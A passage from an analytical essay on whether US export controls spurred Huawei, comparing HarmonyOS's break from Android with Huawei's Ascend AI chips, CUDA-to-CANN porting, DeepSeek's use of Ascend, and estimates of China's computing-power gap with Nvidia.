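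Some of the state's help was itself a response to American controls, so not all of it counts as an alternative explanation to the cutoff. CSIS argues that American restrictions on Huawei and on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, turned chip self-sufficiency from an industrial priority into a national security one. The protected market and the plans of 2014 and 2015 were not responses to American controls.

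### Phone makers that kept Android

Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo sell to the same Chinese customers as Huawei, under the same government, which blocks Google's services in China. Google did not cut them off as it did Huawei, and they kept using Android. If a protected market and official encouragement were enough to make a phone maker leave Android, at least one of them might have left too.

This is the best evidence that the cutoff mattered. It supports the claim about a market in the sense that the cutoff made Huawei a committed customer for its own software. Xiaomi sells many phones in Europe, where buyers want Google's apps. If it dropped Android, it would have to give up those apps or maintain a second system for China. Huawei had already lost Google's apps on its new phones, so it had much less to lose by leaving Android.

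Huawei differs from the other three in ways that weaken the comparison. It designs its own chips, sells network equipment to state-owned companies, and had been working on operating systems since at least 2015. It might have been the first of the four to leave Android even if Google had never cut it off.

Honor is a closer match, since it was part of Huawei until late 2020. Once free of the restrictions, it stayed with Android and was selling phones with Google's apps again in 2021. Its share of the European market fell from 7% in early 2019 to 0.5% in the third quarter of 2021, then recovered to 4% by early 2024, according to Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues. Huawei would quite possibly have kept Android and Google's apps abroad too if it had been allowed to. Honor is weaker evidence of what Huawei would have done in China, because Honor was a budget brand that needed a working system quickly,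 and HarmonyOS belonged to its former owner.

### Studies of other companies on the Entity List

Economists have tried to measure what the Entity List does to Chinese companies in general, and they disagree about whether it makes them more innovative.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched 182 companies on the list with similar companies that were not on it, using patent records up to 2021. Being on the list reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, as measured by citations from later patents. The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies with the most patents in their industry, presumably including Huawei, were less affected.

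Several other studies suggest the opposite. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that restrictions raised the research intensity of Chinese manufacturers by 16.58% the following year. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports increases in patent applications and research spending between 2017 and 2022. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that innovation also increased among the restricted companies' Chinese competitors and suppliers, led by state-owned firms.

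The samples may explain some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List* both studied publicly traded companies, so neither sample includes Huawei, which is privately owned. Research intensity also usually means research spending as a share of revenue. If it does here, it can rise because sales have fallen, as can ITIF's figure for Huawei.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that being on the list cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36% among the 149 listed companies it studied. It found no significant effect on solvency, but it could include only companies with at least three years of financial data after the restrictions began, so any that collapsed sooner would be missing. Huawei also shrank but survived, though its revenue fell by much less.

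The strongest evidence that controls can spur research comes from an older policy. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. They compared goods the rule covered with goods it narrowly left out, which is fairer than comparing Huawei with an ordinary company. Chinese firms that had relied on the restricted goods increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. This makes it more believable that Huawei sped up its work after 2019, but the rule restricted particular goods rather than a single company.

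None of these studies examines HarmonyOS separately. An average across a hundred or more companies is weak evidence of what one very unusual company would have done, and more patents would not necessarily mean a phone operating system people wanted to use. Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues studied Huawei's phones, but their sales data leave out China and stop a year before Huawei put HarmonyOS on its customers' phones.

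## Does a phone operating system tell us about CUDA and AI chips?

Even if Google's withdrawal sped up HarmonyOS, chip controls won't necessarily speed up a rival to Nvidia. Huawei replaced Google in China mostly by writing software and persuading other companies to write more. To replace Nvidia, it must also make advanced chips in very large numbers.

### The two cases layer by layer

| Layer | Huawei's phones | Huawei's AI chips |
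| --- | --- | --- |
| Free starting code | AOSP, a complete working system | PyTorch and other open tools, which need a chip underneath |
| What Huawei must replace | Google's apps and interfaces, and later Android itself | Nvidia's chips, and CUDA with them |
| Developers to win over | Thousands of app makers | A few large AI companies, then everyone else |
| Hardware | Phone chips, which Huawei lost separately in 2020 | AI chips, which need restricted equipment to make |
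| Home market | Hardly used Google's services | Used Nvidia almost exclusively |

Huawei had an easier start on phones than on AI chips because it could keep selling Android phones in China for five years while it wrote a replacement. AI developers also have free software, including PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models. But PyTorch needs a chip to run on, and Huawei can't get a chip factory as easily as it can get free software.

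Few people in China used the services Google withdrew, whereas Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese AI chip market. The chip controls therefore took away something Chinese AI companies depended on. This gives Huawei's AI chips more eager customers than HarmonyOS had, which supports the argument that controls backfire. But the chip controls also hurt Chinese companies at home in a way that Google's withdrawal did not.

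Huawei may find it easier to win over developers in AI than in phones. Every bank, shop and game studio had to rewrite its own app for native HarmonyOS. But once a company like DeepSeek has moved its model to Huawei's chips, people who use the model over the internet don't have to change anything.

### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying enormous tables of numbers. Nvidia's processors do many of these multiplications at once, and CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, lets programmers control them using familiar languages. It began with the same problem as any new platform, since developers wanted machines to run their software on and customers wanted software to run. Nvidia got round this because its gaming cards, which many people already owned, could run CUDA. It has since added large libraries of finely tuned code, according to McMahon, in *Can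 Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*

Most AI developers don't write CUDA code themselves. They describe a model in PyTorch, which runs each operation using a kernel, a small program written for a particular type of chip. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, called CANN, supplies kernels for its Ascend chips. An adapter called torch_npu connects CANN to PyTorch.

A developer moving a model to CANN can copy its weights unchanged but has to adapt the code around them. If CANN has no kernel for an operation, or only a slow one, someone has to write a new one and check that the model still gives the right answers. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the developer may also have to change how the chips exchange data.

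People who only want to run a finished model can take a shortcut by exporting it to ONNX, a standard format that McMahon compares to a PDF, and then running it on Huawei's chips. However, some operations do not export cleanly and still need rewriting.

Huawei's Ascend chips were still hard to use in 2025. An intern who had spent six months with them called the experience "a road full of pitfalls" and said there were few solutions online. Because Huawei maintained its adapter outside PyTorch's main code, changes to PyTorch could break it. Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to help them convert their code, much as Nvidia had helped scientists in CUDA's early years. One commenter guessed that CANN would not be stable and easy to use until 2027.

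### DeepSeek on Ascend chips

By late 2026 Huawei's software had improved a lot, partly with DeepSeek's help. On 30 September DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in several programming tools, including TileLang, a language for writing kernels. Shan and Dylan Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They describe the partnership as a trade, because Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips work and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

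DeepSeek already serves customers this way. In December it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said this setup was handling substantial traffic. Over two hours, the system typically began answering in about 0.28 seconds and then produced roughly 138 tokens, or word fragments, per second for each user. These are good speeds, partly because the system had already processed and cached most of the input. The figures come from TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which gives no comparable figures for Nvidia.

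Training a new model is harder than running a finished one, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chips were succeeding at running models but struggling with training. The article covered a partial success, in which a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training refines a model after its main training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that the Shenzhen government announced the result.

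DeepSeek's next model, V5, should be a better test. The company plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If that works, it will be hard to argue that CUDA is indispensable to a leading Chinese lab. It would be weaker evidence about ordinary companies, which do not have DeepSeek's engineers.

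### Would selling chips keep developers on CUDA?

Dwarkesh Patel gave iPhones and Teslas as examples of products that locked in nobody in China. Huang was not persuaded and cited x86 and ARM in reply. These are two families of processor design, with x86 found in most personal computers and ARM in nearly all phones. Software built for one does not run directly on the other, so customers tend to stay with the one their software runs on. But a company can move them, as Apple did when it began switching its Macs from x86 to ARM in 2020 and supplied software that translated old programs.

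HarmonyOS is a better test of Huang's claim than the iPhone. Someone who swaps one Android phone for another keeps nearly all their apps, much as a driver can change brands of car, but native HarmonyOS requires a new version of every app. This lock-in did not stop Huawei from leaving Android, but it was strong enough that Huawei kept supporting Android apps for five years and local governments offered companies incentives to write native ones.

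Patel also cited Anthropic, which runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and said that the largest customers write many of their own kernels anyway. Huang answered that models tuned for Nvidia do not run better on other chips. DeepSeek's December release supports Patel's argument, since the same published code works with both Ascend and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the customers abroad whom Huang worries about would want a model to work well straight away. DeepSeek's skill at supporting two kinds of chip might help Huawei abroad by making its chips a safe choice.

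If Huang is right that lock-in is strong, that supports arguments both for and against selling chips to China. Selling them would keep Chinese programmers on CUDA and deprive Huawei of users, as he says. But strong lock-in would also make the controls more effective at first, because Chinese companies would lose years of work when they had to leave CUDA. It should also protect Nvidia abroad, where customers have the same reasons to stay. The danger is that Chinese developers, having gone through the work of switching once, would never come back.

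If lock-in is weak, selling chips to Chinese customers will not keep them with Nvidia once Huawei's chips are good enough. Nvidia would still earn money in the meantime, but the sales would bring little lasting influence. Huawei would also struggle to lock in anyone else.

Either way, the argument assumes that Chinese companies can choose what to buy. Beijing has been restricting H200 imports, so a company that prefers CUDA may be unable to get the chip. As with HarmonyOS, the state can cover some of the cost of switching or force companies to bear it.

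### Why the number of chips matters

The phone comparison is weakest on manufacturing. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with complicated machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and China cannot buy them. Huawei could start from Android's open-source code, but there is no open-source version of these machines, and hiring more programmers does not produce a machine.

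McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that American and allied controls on this equipment have kept SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, at what the industry calls 7 nanometres. Nvidia last used that generation of technology for the A100, which it released in 2020. McGuire also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million pieces of AI chip silicon in 2025, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it did not have enough high-bandwidth memory.

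These limits matter less for phones. A phone needs one chip and one operating system that are good enough for its owner, and the owner's phone works no worse because someone else's has a faster chip. AI developers, however, can always use more computing power to train larger models, run more experiments or serve more customers. McGuire estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, and notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

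Huang gives less weight to the manufacturing gap. He told Patel that Blackwell was 50 times better than the previous generation, Hopper, although its transistors had improved by only about 75%. The rest came from better design and software, which Huawei can work on without ASML's machines. This is a fair point, but Nvidia can also keep improving its design and software, and it has better silicon.

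McGuire tried to estimate the gap by comparing the two companies' published plans. The best American chips could do about five times as many calculations per second as Huawei's, according to advertised figures. He expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. He then multiplied each chip's performance by the number its maker might produce.

| Year | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips, median case | Huawei's chips, high case | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
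| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 | 800,000 | Under 3% to about 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | 2 million | About 2% to 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | 4 million | About 1% to 2% |

In the median case for 2025, Huawei's 400,000 chips were about 9% of Nvidia's 4.5 million. If every Nvidia chip had been five times as powerful as each of Huawei's, Huawei's total computing power would have been 1.8% of Nvidia's. McGuire's figure is somewhat higher because not all of Nvidia's chips were its best model, and about a fifth were from the older Hopper generation. To match Nvidia's computing power that year through numbers alone, Huawei would have needed at least 13 million chips.

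Even the median case may be too high for 2025, since the US Commerce Department expected only 200,000 chips. Some of those probably contained silicon that TSMC had illicitly made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. But Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. He did not say what kind, but if he meant finished AI chips in a single year, his figure is far above McGuire's high case.

The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are shakier. In the table, the number of Huawei chips grows faster than the number of Nvidia chips, so Huawei's share falls only because McGuire expected each Nvidia chip to improve much more. He also assumed that every chip Huawei made in 2027 would be an Ascend 950, which on paper has less processing performance than its predecessor, the 910C. The comparison also leaves out other companies, but including them would probably not improve China's position. McGuire estimates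 that Google's own AI chips added about a third to Nvidia's computing power in 2025, while Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, might have added 12% to Huawei's.

### What happened in 2026

McGuire expected Huawei to launch the Ascend 960, its first chip to beat the H200, in the last quarter of 2027. Huawei now plans to launch one version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of that year and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Faster memory is especially useful for running models, and the 960DT should move data to and from its memory 2.4 times as fast as the 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026).

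Releasing the 960 earlier would raise Huawei's share of computing power in 2027, but probably not by much. Even if every chip Huawei made that year were twice as powerful as McGuire assumed, its output in the median case would rise only from about 1% to 2% of Nvidia's.

Supply is still a problem. Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand. Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of the 950's silicon and memory met the target specification, so Huawei sells the weaker parts as lesser versions of the chip. This evidence doesn't show how many chips Huawei made in 2026, but it fits McGuire's view that Huawei's constraint is manufacturing.

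McGuire also thought Huawei was unlikely to spare scarce chips for data centres abroad. Huawei planned to offer its Ascend 950 cloud service worldwide from 30 November (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026) and has explored markets such as Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). Large-scale exports would be much better evidence for the backfire argument than Huawei's sales at home, but a worldwide cloud service could still be quite small.

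His expectations about Nvidia's sales were less accurate. To show what looser controls might do, McGuire supposed that Nvidia would export three million H200s to China in 2026. He also thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing kept most of the better chips out when Washington offered them.

In May 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each, although the United States had approved up to 100,000 per company. H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).

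The figure rose to $2.4 billion the next quarter, before Nvidia stopped shipping, but that was still only about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. McGuire says China provided 20–25% of the company's revenue before the controls. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year, so losing sales in China has not left it short of money for research.

### Nvidia's market share and China's computing power

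Huang and McGuire reach opposite conclusions about the same year because they measure different things. Huang looks at who sells chips in China, and by that measure Huawei is winning. But China is falling further behind in how much computing power it gets, which is what McGuire measures.

Suppose that Chinese companies want a million of Nvidia's H100s but, because of the controls, get 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs instead. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, so the companies have the equivalent of 240,000 H100s. Huawei has 100% of the market, even though Chinese companies have less than a quarter of the computing power they wanted.

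Patel and Huang talked past each other on this point in the April interview. When Patel said that any additional computing power would help China train better models, Huang asked him to acknowledge that "any marginal sales" would benefit the American technology industry, which can be true even if Patel is right.

The backfire argument requires Huawei to spend the revenue from its market share on better chips and more factories, and so eventually produce more computing power. This is plausible over a decade. But Huawei currently can't make enough chips to meet demand, and extra revenue helps only as fast as Chinese companies can replace the chipmaking equipment they are not allowed to buy. Huawei could turn money and engineers into a phone operating system much more directly.

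Beijing seems to be accepting less computing power now to give Huawei that chance. Demand for AI computing is growing in China, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, yet about 600,000 H200s were still stuck in Hong Kong in November. If we use DeepSeek's 60% figure and treat the H200 as no better than the H100, those chips could do the work of a million 910Cs, which is as many as Huawei makes in all of 2026 in McGuire's median case.
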